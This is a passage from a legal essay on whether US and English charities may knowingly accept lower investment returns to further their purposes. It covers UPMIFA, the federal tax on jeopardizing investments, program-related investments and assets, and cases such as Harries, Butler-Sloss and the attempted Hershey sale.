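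California enacted UPMIFA as sections 18501 to 18510 of its Probate Code, which have governed charities' decisions there since January 2009. Section 18503 repeats the NCCUSL text almost word for word, including all eight factors, the duty to diversify and the duty to review gifts. California also adopted an optional rule under which spending more than 7 percent of an endowment's average value in a year creates a rebuttable presumption of imprudence, except for colleges and universities. For a $100 million endowment, 7 percent is $7 million, more than twenty times the annual cost of the clinic loan. The rule covers spending and doesn't authorize low returns, but the comparison gives some sense of how small the loan's cost is.

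For several years, California charities also had to meet an older investment test. Section 5240 of the California Corporations Code applies to nonprofit public benefit corporations, a common form for California charities that is distinct from for-profit public benefit corporations like OpenAI Group PBC. It requires their boards to "avoid speculation" and to consider the probable income and the safety of the capital, much as the Massachusetts court told trustees in 1830. The Probate Code expressly left this duty in place. *Good News on the Investment Front*, by the law firm Adler & Colvin, reported that the bill AB 792 brought the two tests together. Since 2016, a board that complies with UPMIFA, where that act applies, automatically satisfies the older test.

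### The federal tax on jeopardizing investments

Unlike UPMIFA, federal tax law sets a fixed penalty for a private foundation's bad investments. Under section 4944 of the Internal Revenue Code, the IRS can tax a foundation that makes a jeopardizing investment at 10 percent of the amount invested for each year or part of a year in the taxable period. If the foundation doesn't remove the money from jeopardy in time, it owes another 25 percent. A manager who knowingly and willfully took part, without reasonable cause, owes 10 percent as well, up to $10,000 for each investment. Managers who refuse to help undo the investment owe a further 5 percent, up to $20,000.

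These rates are high enough to worry a careful lawyer. If a private foundation made the $10 million clinic loan and the IRS judged it a jeopardizing investment, the foundation would owe a first tax of $1 million a year, more than three times the interest it was giving up to help the clinics.

Under a regulation that the Treasury issued in 1972, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Initial taxes*, managers make a jeopardizing investment if they fail to use "ordinary business care and prudence" in providing for the foundation's long-term and short-term financial needs. The IRS must judge them on the facts at the time they invested, so a later loss doesn't make a prudent investment jeopardizing. It examines each investment separately but takes the whole portfolio into account, and no type of investment is automatically forbidden. The regulation still gives the tax rate on jeopardizing investments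 as 5 percent, but the statute, the U.S. Code's *Taxes on investments which jeopardize charitable purpose* (2011), sets it at 10 percent.

The regulation's examples concern risk, and none resembles a low-interest loan to a sound borrower. For example, a foundation with $100,000 puts $5,000 into an established company with good earnings, $10,000 into a company with an uneven record and too little capital, and $8,000 into a new company with an untried product. The first investment is fine, but the others may be jeopardizing. The second is also fine if the foundation's money would help fix the company's shortage of capital, as is the third if the company's managers have a record of starting businesses and it has already received substantial orders. The regulation also lists practices that will be closely scrutinized, including trading on borrowed money, commodity futures and short selling.

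But the regulation doesn't mention mission either. Under it, managers may consider the expected return, the risk of rising or falling prices, and the need for diversification. Program-related investments, which a foundation makes primarily for charity and with no significant purpose of earning income, are exempt from the tax. A foundation that wanted both to help the clinics and to make money couldn't use that exemption, and the regulation didn't specify whether helping the clinics counted as a reason to accept 4 percent.

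The uniform act that preceded UPMIFA, approved in 1972, required "ordinary business care and prudence", as the Treasury regulation did, and lacked UPMIFA's list of eight factors. When UPMIFA replaced it in 2006, the drafters added that list, which includes an asset's relationship to the charity's purposes. The Treasury did not change its regulation. A foundation in most states therefore had to consider its purposes under state law, but risked a federal tax under a test that listed only financial factors.

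Lawyers disagreed about how serious the danger was. Patterson Belknap's *IRS Rationalizes Prudence Standards for Mission-Related Investments of Private Foundations* (2015) calls the risk theoretical but says it affected some foundations' decisions. Morgan Lewis' *IRS Provides Guidance on Mission-Related Investments by Private Foundations* (2015) reports that many managers and their lawyers had long felt comfortable making such investments. A 2004 survey by the tax scholar Richard Schmalbeck, which Cornell quotes, found no court case that interpreted the idea of a jeopardizing investment.

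### Notice 2015-62

The IRS answered in September 2015 with Notice 2015-62, *Investments Made for Charitable Purposes*. The IRS reasoned that section 4944 taxes only jeopardizing investments, and an investment isn't jeopardizing if the foundation's managers used ordinary business care and prudence. The regulation lists some factors that managers may consider, but the list isn't complete, so the IRS concluded that they may consider all the relevant facts, including how an investment relates to the foundation's charitable purposes.

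The IRS concluded that managers don't have to choose only the investments with the highest return, the lowest risk or the greatest liquidity. In its example, a foundation whose managers use ordinary care owes no tax on a lower-return investment that furthers its purposes. The IRS cited the opening duty and the eighth factor in section 3 of UPMIFA in support.

The argument is sound as a reading of the regulation, which says that managers "may" take the financial factors into account but does not limit them to those factors. The managers must still meet the rest of the test, however, including providing for the foundation's financial needs. A private foundation with a $100 million fund that earns 6.7 percent can distribute 5 percent of its assets a year from its earnings. If it put the entire fund into loans at 4 percent, its distributions would exceed its earnings, and it would have a much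 harder time claiming the Notice's protection.

The Notice doesn't specify how far below the market a return may fall. Morgan Lewis wrote that foundations may accept a "somewhat lower" return, but "somewhat" is the firm's own word. Adler & Colvin (2015) wrote more cautiously that the IRS "will not necessarily" penalize a foundation for such an investment, and that a charitable purpose may help the foundation avoid the tax. This is probably the safer reading, since the outcome depends on whether the managers were prudent in the particular case.

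The Notice also protects against only one tax. Patterson Belknap warned that it gives no protection if an investment is imprudent under state law or other federal law. Under the regulation, satisfying either section 4944 or state law doesn't excuse anyone from the other. A foundation could owe the IRS nothing for its clinic loan and still have to defend the loan to the state attorney general.

Section 4944 doesn't apply to public charities, so for them the Notice is at most a persuasive opinion about what prudence means. Lawyers who want a permissive reading of UPMIFA now cite the IRS, but this support is not fully independent, because the IRS cited UPMIFA to support its own reading of federal law. The IRS also doesn't enforce UPMIFA, and a state court could disagree with the IRS's view.

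Cornell still treated the Notice as current guidance in spring 2026. At the start of that year, the regulation still listed only the financial factors, and the Treasury had not added the Notice's reasoning to it. Foundations therefore depend on a notice, which the IRS can withdraw more easily than the Treasury can change a regulation. A board that wants to rely on the Notice should first check that it is still in force.

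### One factor against seven

Cornell doubts that the eighth factor does much good in practice. She argues that when a board weighs seven financial factors against one for the mission, the mission becomes one consideration among many instead of the reason for acting. The board makes the loan smaller, sets stricter terms or accepts fewer kinds of borrower, and often ends up not lending at all. She bases this partly on her work advising charities that manage donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend how to use the money. Many of these charities, she reports, can't document enough financial prudence to go ahead with a low-return investment.

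This is an unconvincing account of what the law requires, and Cornell answers it herself in a footnote. UPMIFA doesn't require boards to weigh the eight factors equally, and nothing in it stops them from giving the mission a great deal of weight.

Counting the factors is misleading. A board has to know about inflation, taxes and general economic conditions whatever its goals, and these may favor the clinic loan. Of the seven, only the expected return and the need to preserve capital will regularly count against a below-market investment. The charity's purposes also appear in section 3's opening duty and in its exception to diversification.

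Cornell is more persuasive about how investment committees behave. She observes that investment professionals dominate this field and apply the kind of prudence they know best. A committee can easily compare a 7 percent return with a 4 percent one, but it has no such figure for the health of the clinics' patients, and UPMIFA doesn't provide one.

Because there are no fixed weights, a confident board can give the mission as much weight as it reasonably thinks right, and a critic will find it hard to prove that the weight should have been smaller. But this freedom seems risky to a nervous board, because nobody can assure it in advance that it has struck the right balance. Some commentators want legislatures to solve this with a safe harbor, a rule that protects any board that meets stated conditions. Cornell thinks charities already have a better solution for loans they make mainly to help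 people, which is to stop treating those loans as investments.

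## The view that some assets are held for charity first

Private foundations have made loans like this since 1968. They are called program-related investments in federal tax law, which treats them much like grants. UPMIFA has a similar category, the program-related asset, which is open to public charities as well. Boards rarely use it for loans, and lawyers disagree about how much it covers. In either category, the health charity's board has to show that it made its 4 percent loan to rural clinics to help their patients, but it doesn't have to defend the loan as a way to earn money.

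### How the Ford Foundation began to lend

In April 1967, Ford Foundation staff told the trustees that a foundation could combine gift and investment instead of choosing between them, according to the foundation's *Unleashing the Power of Endowments* (2017). They described a range of options from an outright grant to something close to a market investment. The clinic loan falls within that range because the clinics have to repay $10 million with interest, while the charity gives up the $300,000 a year that it could have earned elsewhere.

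The following summer Lou Winnick, the colleague whose idea John McCloy had dismissed, proposed a special account for investments in minority-owned businesses, housing and conservation. He expected each dollar to do "double, triple, or even higher multiple duty," partly by bringing in banks and insurance companies, which did not take part in ordinary grants. The trustees authorized $10 million, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Supporting Economic Justice*, and the foundation obtained an IRS ruling allowing the investments. John Simon, a Yale law professor who ran the smaller Taconic Foundation, worked out a legal framework for foundations to lend to for-profit companies.

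One of the first investments was half a million dollars in preferred stock to help build Progress Plaza in Philadelphia, the country's first shopping center owned and run by African Americans. Insurance companies gave a good credit rating only to retailers with at least $1 million in assets, and the local merchants had less. Within a couple of years the center had to bring in white-owned chains to keep its financing, and many local shops couldn't compete with them. Still, Ford's money helped the center get through its early years, and African Americans have owned it ever since.

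The rest of the portfolio had mixed results too. Some businesses failed or didn't repay their loans, and the investments cost much more to administer than grants. Bruce Classon, an outside evaluator Ford hired in 1970, found poor accounting and doubted that the staff had the expertise to judge investments in both catfish farming and steel. A 1972 evaluation estimated that every Ford dollar had brought in five from other investors, though some of them might have invested anyway. By 1973 one trustee, the economist Vivian Henderson, was complaining that Ford had become too cautious and was examining proposals the way a bank would.

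### The three federal tests

Congress introduced the tax on jeopardizing investments in 1969. A stake in a shopping center whose tenants can't get credit might well look like a jeopardizing investment, so section 4944(c) of the Code exempts program-related investments. Cornell argues that the exemption follows from the reason for the tax, which was to stop foundations from losing money on risky investments before they could spend it on charity. That concern doesn't arise when the investment is itself a way of using the money for charity.

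The IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)* summarizes the two tests in the statute, and a Treasury regulation adds a third:

- The investment's primary purpose must be charitable, in a broad sense that includes education, science and religion.
- Producing income or capital gains must not be a significant purpose.
- Influencing legislation or taking part in a political campaign must not be a purpose at all.

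To meet the primary-purpose test in *Reg. 53.4944-3 Exception for Program-Related Investments*, an investment must significantly further the foundation's charitable work, and the foundation must be able to show that it would not have invested "but for" that connection. If the health charity is a private foundation, its clinic loan passes easily, because a board that only wanted income would have taken the 7 percent available elsewhere at the same risk. A market-rate bond from a profitable hospital chain probably fails, because the board might have bought it anyway.

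Under the regulation, a test of whether income is a significant purpose is whether people investing only for profit would be likely to accept the same terms. No bank would lend to the clinics at 4 percent if it could get 7 percent for the same risk, so the loan does well on this test too. Cornell reports that foundation lawyers usually treat below-market terms as enough to pass. The regulation doesn't require such terms, but they are much easier to document than a board's state of mind.

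The company that receives the money doesn't have to be poor or charitable. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation lends at a below-market rate to a large, financially secure company to persuade it to build a plant in a run-down urban area that it would otherwise avoid. The loan qualifies because the company is the means of bringing jobs to the area. When the Treasury revised the regulation in 2016, it added that the results would be the same if a company in the examples were a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

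In another example, a foundation buys $100,000 of common stock and spends the dividends on its charitable work. The stock doesn't qualify, because only the income from it serves the foundation's purpose. The same reasoning would count against the OpenAI Foundation if it held its shares only to pay for grants.

### Investments that pay well

A program-related investment can make money. The regulation's first example, which dates from 1972, is a loan to a small business in a poor area at less than the market rate for comparable risk. The foundation may still earn as much as it does on its conventional investments, or more, because riskier loans carry higher interest rates. For example, if a clinic is close to bankruptcy and other lenders would want 12 percent, a foundation that charges 8 percent gives up four percentage points, even if its ordinary investments return only 7 percent.

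The Treasury proposed nine more examples in April 2012 and adopted them, with changes, in April 2016. One example (Federal Register, 2016) concerns a new company in a developing country that will collect recyclable waste that now goes to landfills and incinerators. A few commercial investors who care about the environment have bought shares, but the company can't raise the rest of the money it needs because the expected return is too low for this type of investment. A foundation then buys shares on the same terms as the first investors. The risk is high, and so is the return if the business succeeds. The purchase still qualifies because the foundation buys the shares mainly to reduce pollution.

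The high return in the example is what the foundation would earn if the investment succeeded. The expected return, which also accounts for the chance of failure, is below market. For instance, a $1 million stake with a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $8 million and a nine-in-ten chance of becoming worthless has an expected value of only $800,000. The example doesn't cover investments expected to earn the full market return, and a foundation making one would have a harder time showing that income was not a significant purpose. The Treasury didn't rule out such investments, however. When a commenter asked it to state that the return could exceed the prime rate, the benchmark rate for bank loans, it replied that nothing in the examples suggested a fixed ceiling.

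Between 1968 and 2017, the Ford Foundation put more than $670 million into program-related investments in fields that included affordable housing, financial services and the arts, and the fund broke even or better. Breaking even over half a century would disappoint an ordinary investor, but the foundation would have recovered none of the money if it had made grants instead.

The order in which a board considers money and mission can also matter. Cornell cites a 2020 private letter ruling (an IRS decision about one taxpayer's case) on an impact fund that checked its financial targets before it considered charitable results. The IRS found that the fund's commercial side was not sufficiently subordinate to its charitable purpose. Other charities can't rely on the ruling as precedent, but it suggests that the health foundation should first decide which patients it wants to reach and then work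 out what interest the clinics can afford.

### When terms or circumstances change

If the clinics need two more years to repay, the foundation can extend the loan without losing the exemption, since it is changing the terms mainly for charitable reasons. It can also ordinarily change the terms to protect its own money. In an example from *Reg. 53.4944-3 Exception for Program-Related Investments*, a foundation owns all the voting stock of a company that runs into financial and management trouble. The foundation may sell the company, lease out its assets or hire outside managers who have an option to buy it. Any of these would cut back the charitable work for which the foundation invested, but any investment it still holds afterwards remains program-related.

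The investment can lose its status if the foundation changes the terms mainly to earn more, for instance by raising the clinics' interest rate as high as the market allows. The IRS would then apply the ordinary test of business care and prudence. A critical change in circumstances can have the same effect, such as when the investment begins to serve an illegal purpose or the private interests of the foundation's managers. The tax can't apply until at least 30 days after the foundation or one of its managers learns of such a change in circumstances.

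A foundation can prepare for some of this by deciding in advance when to exit an investment. In the Federal Register, the Treasury says that an exit condition can be an important sign that the foundation's aim was charitable, if the foundation sets the condition at the outset and ties it to that aim. For example, a foundation that buys shares in a company running rural clinics could commit to selling them once banks are willing to finance the company.

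### The payout and business-holdings rules

In *Commentary on Beyond PRIs* (2026), a reply to Cornell, the New York University law professor Jill Manny thinks the major benefit comes from the rule that foundations must pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year, rather than from the tax exemption. She points out that the IRS hardly ever penalizes a jeopardizing investment. She found little evidence that it even questioned foundations that had put all their money with Bernard Madoff, whose investment firm was a fraud.

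Program-related investments count toward that 5 percent. A foundation with $100 million has to distribute about $5 million a year. If it lends $5 million to the clinics as a program-related investment, it has met the requirement for that year, and the clinics still owe it the money. A mission-related investment on the same terms would not count. Cornell thinks this double benefit invites abuse and is the reason lawyers want so much paperwork.

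Program-related investments are also exempt from the limit on business holdings, as the Journal of Accountancy notes. A private foundation and its insiders together may generally own no more than 20 percent of a business. Congress set the limit in 1969 to stop donors from using foundations to keep control of their companies, and to prevent foundation managers from being distracted by running them. The exception would let the foundation in the Treasury's example own all the voting stock of its troubled company. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so it would need an exception of this kind if it were a private foundation.

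In return, the foundation has to monitor how a borrower that isn't a charity uses the money. It must investigate the borrower beforehand, sign a written agreement, obtain financial reports and report to the IRS. A commercial lender would ask for most of this. Even so, only about 1 percent of American foundations made program-related investments in a typical year between 2000 and 2010, according to a study that Cornell cites.

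### UPMIFA's exclusion of program-related assets

Public charities have no payout requirement, and section 4944 doesn't apply to them. If they want to lend to clinics at 4 percent, they mostly need to consider state law. UPMIFA's investment rules cover a charity's institutional funds, a term that excludes program-related assets. A program-related asset is one that a charity holds "primarily to accomplish a charitable purpose" and "not primarily for investment." The board doesn't have to apply the eight factors to such an asset or include it when diversifying the portfolio.

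NCCUSL's official comments explain the exclusion with the example of a university that buys land for a dormitory. The university's classrooms and offices are also worth money, but it doesn't own them as financial assets. Without the exclusion, the trustees might have to justify keeping the library instead of selling it and investing the proceeds.

The comments also say that an asset with only a "tangential tie" to a charity's purpose is still subject to the investment rules if the charity holds it primarily for investment. The health charity's shares in a large drug company are an example, since it owns them to make money.

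In a second example, the drafters describe a program that makes below-market loans to businesses in poor city neighborhoods. Such a program may be primarily charitable even though the loans are partly investments. The charity running it should set criteria that fit its charitable purposes and adopt "reasonable credit standards" that make repayment more likely. The clinic loan closely resembles these loans, so the health charity could plausibly treat it as a program-related asset.

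The charity could also treat the same loan as an ordinary investment and defend it under the eighth factor. The choice depends on why it holds the loan. In a short summary of her article, Cornell writes that mission-related investments and program-related assets differ in their legal character, not in how much good they do.

Where the exclusion takes an asset outside UPMIFA, the charity remains subject to the general law of charitable trusts or nonprofit corporations, as NCCUSL notes. The directors must still act carefully and loyally, but they don't have to meet UPMIFA's more detailed test for investments.

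### Cornell's argument for putting impact first

Cornell believes that public charities have overlooked this exclusion and could use it for a wide range of loans and share purchases. Her best evidence is the drafters' example of the neighborhood loans. A charity expects these loans to be repaid with interest, but the drafters still classed them as charitable. So an asset can earn money and still fall outside the investment rules.

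She also relies on the resemblance to federal law. In a 2003 memorandum, Susan Gary, a law professor and the drafting committee's reporter, traced the definition to section 4944. Cornell concludes that boards can use the federal tests as a conservative guide, since anything that qualifies as a program-related investment should also qualify as a program-related asset. Because Congress wrote the 1969 rules to restrict private foundations, she finds it odd to suppose that public charities have less freedom than those foundations to make such loans. This history makes her reading less surprising, though a federal tax law can't settle the meaning of a state statute.

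Cornell proposes a standard she calls "purpose prudence." Under it, a board would ask how likely an investment is to achieve its charitable aim, whether the charity can expect to get its money back and use it again, and what protections are sensible for the amount at stake. The board wouldn't have to show that the return was adequate for the risk. For the clinic loan, the directors would spend less time comparing 4 percent with 7 percent and more time finding out whether the clinics could treat more patients.

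Cornell is mainly concerned with donor-advised funds, which hold more than $325 billion. Critics complain that too much of that money sits idle. Many of the public charities that run these funds have very broad purposes. Vanguard Charitable, for instance, exists to "increase philanthropy and maximize its impact over time." Cornell argues that investments that put impact first are a natural way to pursue such a purpose, because the same money can do good more than once.

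This breadth is also a weakness in her argument. She accepts that an animal welfare charity probably can't treat loans for affordable housing as program-related assets, because they don't serve its purpose. But if a charity's purpose is to increase philanthropy in general, almost any investment with some social benefit will fit. Requiring investments to match the charity's purpose would then rule out very little, and most of the protection would have to come from the other safeguards.

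Cornell's employer, the impact investing adviser Social Finance, would probably gain business if more charities followed her advice, though she writes that the views are her own. Outsiders can check her reading of the statute more easily than her reports of boards that turned down worthwhile loans. She acknowledges that no court or regulator has expressly endorsed that reading.

### "Primarily" and "no significant purpose"

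The state definition is looser than the federal one. Income can't be a significant purpose of a private foundation's program-related investment, but UPMIFA allows that as long as income isn't the primary purpose. Suppose the health charity lends to the clinics at 6 percent instead of 4 and is counting on the $600,000 a year in interest to pay its staff. The loan would probably fail the federal test because income is a significant purpose. It could pass the state test if the charity still made it mainly for the patients.

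The drafters may not have meant to be so generous. According to Cornell, who relies on an article by Gary, the committee replaced "significant purpose" with "primarily for investment" to stop charities from investing for profit, losing money and then saying they had been pursuing their mission all along. The committee wanted charities to establish a dominant charitable purpose before a deal closed.

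Its wording doesn't express this very well. "Primarily" permits more financial motive than "no significant purpose," and the definition doesn't specify when a charity must form its purpose. It covers an asset "held" for charity, which could refer to the reason the charity owns it today. A university might buy land as an investment and build a dormitory on it ten years later. It would be strange to keep treating the site as an investment because the dormitory wasn't planned at the start. But the university has put the land to a new use, while a charity that relabels a failed investment has changed only its explanation. A court could therefore accept the university's change and reject the relabeling. To be safe, a board should record its purpose before it invests and record any real change of use when it happens.

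New York defines a program-related asset more narrowly, as one that a charity holds "not for investment under the terms of the gift instrument" but primarily for a "programmatic purpose." The state's drafters avoided "charitable purpose" because a charity could claim that everything it owns serves one, and so escape the investment rules. New York also left out "primarily" before "for investment," so a loan that is partly an investment may fall outside the definition even if the charity makes it mainly to help people. This is a problem for Cornell's argument in New York, because the neighborhood loans in the official comments are loans of this kind.

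### Whether charities need the exclusion

Manny agrees that public charities should be free to put impact first, but she thinks Cornell relies on the wrong part of UPMIFA. On her reading, the drafters wrote the exclusion with buildings and land in mind. A college might buy houses near its campus and rent them out until it needs the site. The rents could make the houses look like a poor investment, but the exclusion means the investment rules don't apply to them. Manny thinks the drafters never meant charities to use the exclusion to invest charitable money. A board that wants to lend to clinics can rely on section 3 of UPMIFA, with Notice 2015-62 as support.

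Her account of the examples leaves out the neighborhood loans, which are hard to explain as a matter of land and buildings, so Cornell has the better reading of the official comments. But Manny is right that the exclusion often adds little, since a prudent board could probably justify the $10 million clinic loan under the ordinary rules.

The exclusion would matter more for a larger loan. If the health charity lent $40 million of its $100 million fund to clinics at 4 percent, the whole fund would earn 5.8 percent, well below the roughly 6.5 percent the charity needs to cover its spending and inflation. The board would have trouble defending the loan as part of its investment portfolio. If the loan is a program-related asset, the portfolio consists of the remaining $60 million, which still earns 7 percent. The charity earns $5.8 million a year either way, and a careful board would have to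 plan for that.

Lending from an endowment may also raise a problem. Cornell compares program-related assets to grants in the form of investments, and a grant from an endowment has to satisfy UPMIFA's rules on spending. If a loan counted as spending, even the $10 million loan from a $100 million endowment would exceed California's 7 percent threshold for presumed imprudence. The charity could reply that it hasn't spent the money because the clinics have to pay it back, but that would make the loan sound more like an investment. A board can avoid the problem by using money that donors gave without endowment restrictions.

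### Preventing charities from relabeling bad investments

The most serious worry about the exclusion is that a charity could use it to excuse almost any bad investment, since nearly every business does somebody some good. Suppose the health charity puts $1 million into a failing gym that belongs to a director's cousin, and the board explains that exercise is good for people. If the board's word were enough, a charity could avoid the investment rules whenever it could think of a way that an investment might serve its mission.

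Weak supervision adds to the problem. More than half of the jurisdictions in a 2016 study had fewer than three full-time staff overseeing charities in the attorney general's office. Cornell cites the study to reassure boards that act in good faith that they run little risk, but the shortage of staff also lowers the risk for boards that act in bad faith.

Cornell's own safeguards begin with a written record made before the charity invests. The board should state which of its charitable purposes the investment serves, whom it will help and how, and why an investment will work better than a grant. For the clinic loan, the board could name the counties, estimate how many more patients the clinics will treat, and explain that the clinics need $10 million for buildings now and can repay it later from their fees.

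The terms also have to make sense. A charity may lend at a lower rate than a bank would, but it should find out whether the borrower can repay and what will happen if it can't. It can also write its charitable aims into the contract. In a 2016 example from the Federal Register, a foundation buys shares in a drug company's subsidiary to develop a vaccine for a disease that mostly affects poor people in developing countries. The subsidiary must sell the vaccine to them at a price they can afford and publish its research, but it may keep its patents and charge other customers the market rate. If the company later wants to sell only to rich countries, the foundation can enforce the contract.

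Finally, private people may benefit only incidentally. The private benefit must be a natural by-product of the charitable work and must not be out of proportion to the public benefit, two tests the IRS has used since at least 1978, as Cornell explains. Suppose the clinics belong to their doctors, who save $300,000 a year in interest. If they use the money to stay open on weekends in a county with no other doctor, their gain is probably incidental. If they pay themselves another $300,000, the charity has made a gift to the doctors, even if it sincerely said it was helping patients.

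Stricter rules apply to insiders. Federal law taxes transactions in which an insider gets more from a charity than the charity gets in return, and a below-market loan to a director's own business could easily be one. The rule for donor-advised funds is even stricter, because a loan that gives a donor more than an incidental benefit can lead to a tax even if the donor pays the full market rate.

These safeguards work better against self-dealing than against poor judgment. A competent lawyer can write a charitable purpose for the gym, and a board may sincerely believe it. The federal "but for" question is harder to get around, because the board must compare the investment with what it would otherwise have done. The gym is hard to justify on that comparison if the charity had never thought of investing in gyms until the cousin needed money. UPMIFA doesn't require boards to ask this question,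 but Cornell recommends it as an aid.

If a regulator or court rejects the label, the ordinary investment rules apply to the asset. A private foundation could then owe the tax on jeopardizing investments. A public charity would have to defend the asset under UPMIFA, and a court could undo the deal, remove the directors or make them repay losses. So a board that regards its clinic loan as charity should still record what the loan costs and how the charity can afford it.

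## Whether courts accept a knowing loss of return

American courts have hardly ever had to decide whether a charity's board may knowingly accept a lower return for the sake of its purpose. Richard Schmalbeck thought the federal rule on jeopardizing investments was so vague that it should have produced many lawsuits. But in his 2004 survey he found only private letter rulings, a few published IRS rulings and some cases on side issues. In spring 2026, Cornell wrote that there still appeared to be no case on the rule's central idea.

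Therefore, neither a board that accepts a low return nor its critics can cite a court decision in their support. Cornell thinks cautious lawyers mistake the lack of cases for disapproval. A more likely explanation for the lack is that few people have both the right to sue and a reason to. If the health charity makes its clinic loan, the patients benefit, and the attorney general's small staff will probably never notice the interest the charity gave up.

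Judges have come closest to addressing the question in two English cases on ethical investment and in a Pennsylvania dispute over the sale of the Hershey chocolate company.

### The Bishop of Oxford's case

The Church Commissioners manage money that supports the clergy of the Church of England. By 1991 they refused to invest in armaments, gambling, tobacco and newspapers, and had a policy on companies in South Africa. The Bishop of Oxford, himself a commissioner, thought the South African policy too weak. In *Harries v Church Commissioners* (1992), he and two other priests asked the court to declare that the commissioners must have regard to promoting the Christian faith and may not act incompatibly with it.

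The judge, Sir Donald Nicholls, refused both declarations as ambiguous and unnecessary. He also set out general principles, which charities and their regulator followed for thirty years. Mr Justice Green (2022) reviewed them at length in *Butler-Sloss and ors v Charity Commission for England and Wales and anor*.

Nicholls reasoned that most charities need more money, so trustees usually serve the charity's purpose best by seeking the highest return that is commercially prudent. He allowed exceptions, which he thought would be comparatively rare. If the trustees of a cancer charity are satisfied that tobacco shares conflict with its work, they should not buy them, "even if it would be likely to result in significant financial detriment." Trustees may also avoid shares that would drive away donors or make people less willing to accept the charity's help, but they must weigh that harm against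 the likely financial loss. They may act on a purely moral objection only where there is no risk of a significant financial loss.

The passage about tobacco appears to allow trustees to lose money, but Nicholls didn't expect them to need that permission, because a cancer charity that avoids tobacco still has nearly the whole market to choose from. He also didn't need any of these remarks to decide the case, so they are weak authority for a board that faces a large and certain loss. They do show that he would let trustees risk more money the more directly an investment conflicts with the charity's purpose.

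Pension trustees have much less freedom. In *Cowan v Scargill* (1985), union representatives on the board of the mineworkers' pension scheme had blocked a plan to invest overseas and in energy companies that competed with coal. The court held that the trustees had to seek the best return for the scheme's members. It accepted that members might occasionally prefer some other benefit to money, but as Green pointed out, they would in effect have to consent. A charity has no members who can consent on its behalf, and Green took this as a reason to leave the decision to its trustees.

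### A climate policy that might cost money

The Ashden Trust had about £42 million and the Mark Leonard Trust about £22 million. Both were grant-making charities founded by members of the Sainsbury family, and both worked mainly to protect the environment and help people in need. They already avoided fossil fuel companies, apart from single shares that let them press for greener policies at shareholder meetings. By 2020 the trustees believed many of the trusts' other holdings also worked against the charities' purposes.

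The trustees wrote a new policy to align their portfolios with the Paris Agreement, the 2016 treaty that aims to keep global warming well below 2°C. The policy ruled out fossil fuels, tobacco and weapons, as well as any company in the bottom half of the ratings for environmental, social and governance conduct, unless the investment managers could make a strong case for that company. A barrister for the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, pointed out that this excluded more than half of all publicly traded companies. The charities' investment manager, Cazenove, estimated that the restrictions removed about 20 percent of the available investments, though the trustees expected the real share to be much higher.

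The trustees couldn't work out what the policy would cost. They admitted it might lose money in the short term, but thought the risk would shrink over longer periods. They had set a target return of 4 percentage points a year above inflation, after fees and averaged over five years. Cazenove accepted the target, which was in line with the published returns of large charities such as the Wellcome Trust. If the policy had fallen short by one percentage point on the 85 percent of the money Cazenove managed, the two charities would have lost about £540,000 a year, or roughly a sixth of what they gave in grants.

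Because the decision was so important, the trustees asked the High Court to approve it in advance. They argued that Nicholls had banned investments that directly conflict with a charity's purposes. If so, they had to exclude those investments and did not need to consider how much return they would lose.

Green rejected that reading, and added that if Nicholls had meant it, other judges shouldn't follow him. Under an absolute ban, trustees could breach their duty by failing to spot a conflicting company. That was a real risk in this case, because companies didn't have to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers. He held that trustees have discretion. If they reasonably believe that an investment may conflict with the charity's purposes, they must balance how likely and how serious the conflict is against how likely and how serious the financial effect of excluding the investment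 would be. They may also consider the risk of losing donors or damaging the charity's reputation.

The Charity Commission and the Attorney General agreed with this approach but opposed approval of the policy. They said the trustees hadn't properly weighed the possible loss or recorded how they weighed it. Green agreed that the trustees would have been wise to set out their reasons, but he approved the policy because he found that they had taken specialist advice on the conflict, set a return target that their manager thought attainable, and planned to check the results regularly against recognized benchmarks.

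English trustees must therefore show that they had reasonable grounds for seeing a conflict, that they seriously considered the financial cost, and that their policy is proportionate. They don't have to put an exact figure on the loss. They also don't have to persuade the judge that they struck the best balance, since a court may not criticize a reasonable policy merely because it would have chosen another.

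*Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, concludes that the decision gives trustees broader discretion than lawyers had understood. *Responsible investment and charities*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, adds that the decision matters to charities well beyond those with an environmental focus.

But the trustees had only accepted a risk of losing money, and they hoped to lose none in the long run. Green didn't have to decide whether they could have adopted the policy if they knew it would cost two percentage points of return every year. Mondaq's *Does Butler-Sloss and Ors v The Charity Commission and Attorney General Go Far Enough* argues that trustees of private trusts, and arguably of charities too, need another case on investments known to earn less. Green's test suggests that charities may sometimes accept a known loss, because he told trustees to weigh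 how serious the loss might be, which would be pointless if the law forbade every serious loss. A known loss would presumably need a more serious conflict to justify it than a possible one.

### The English power to make social investments

An English charity that wanted to make the 4 percent clinic loan would probably not need to rely on this case. Lawyers used to be unsure whether trustees could use their ordinary investment powers when they might not expect a positive financial return. Parliament responded with the Charities (Protection and Social Investment) Act 2016, which gives charities a separate power to make social investments, meaning those made "with a view to both" directly furthering the charity's purposes and achieving a financial return.

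Trustees who use this power have separate duties, which replace the ordinary duties to consider whether an investment is suitable and whether the portfolio is diversified. The two Sainsbury charities weren't using the power, so it played no part in Green's decision.

The nearest American equivalent is UPMIFA's program-related asset, for which a board has to decide whether it holds the asset mainly for charity or for investment. An English board doesn't have to rank the two, but its investment must directly further the charity's purpose, so shares that only earn money for grants would not qualify.

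### The attempted sale of Hershey

The Milton Hershey School Trust pays for a boarding school for about 1,700 children from poor families. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff 2008) reports that the trust held about 30 percent of the Hershey Company's shares, which carried more than 75 percent of the votes and made up over half of the trust's wealth. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the trust is not subject to the federal limit on private foundations' business holdings. Congress apparently created the exemption partly with Hershey in mind.

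In 2002 the trustees decided to sell the controlling stake and diversify. The office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had reportedly urged them to diversify a few months earlier. But when the Wall Street Journal reported the planned sale on July 25, people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs and began to protest. Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale.

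Fisher conceded that diversifying would be desirable, but argued that nothing required the trust to do so at once. He also argued that the public at large is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that harms the public. The trustees replied that a charity benefits the public by achieving its purpose, not through the jobs its assets happen to support. Hershey's deed of trust named only the school as a beneficiary and gave the trustees full power over investments.

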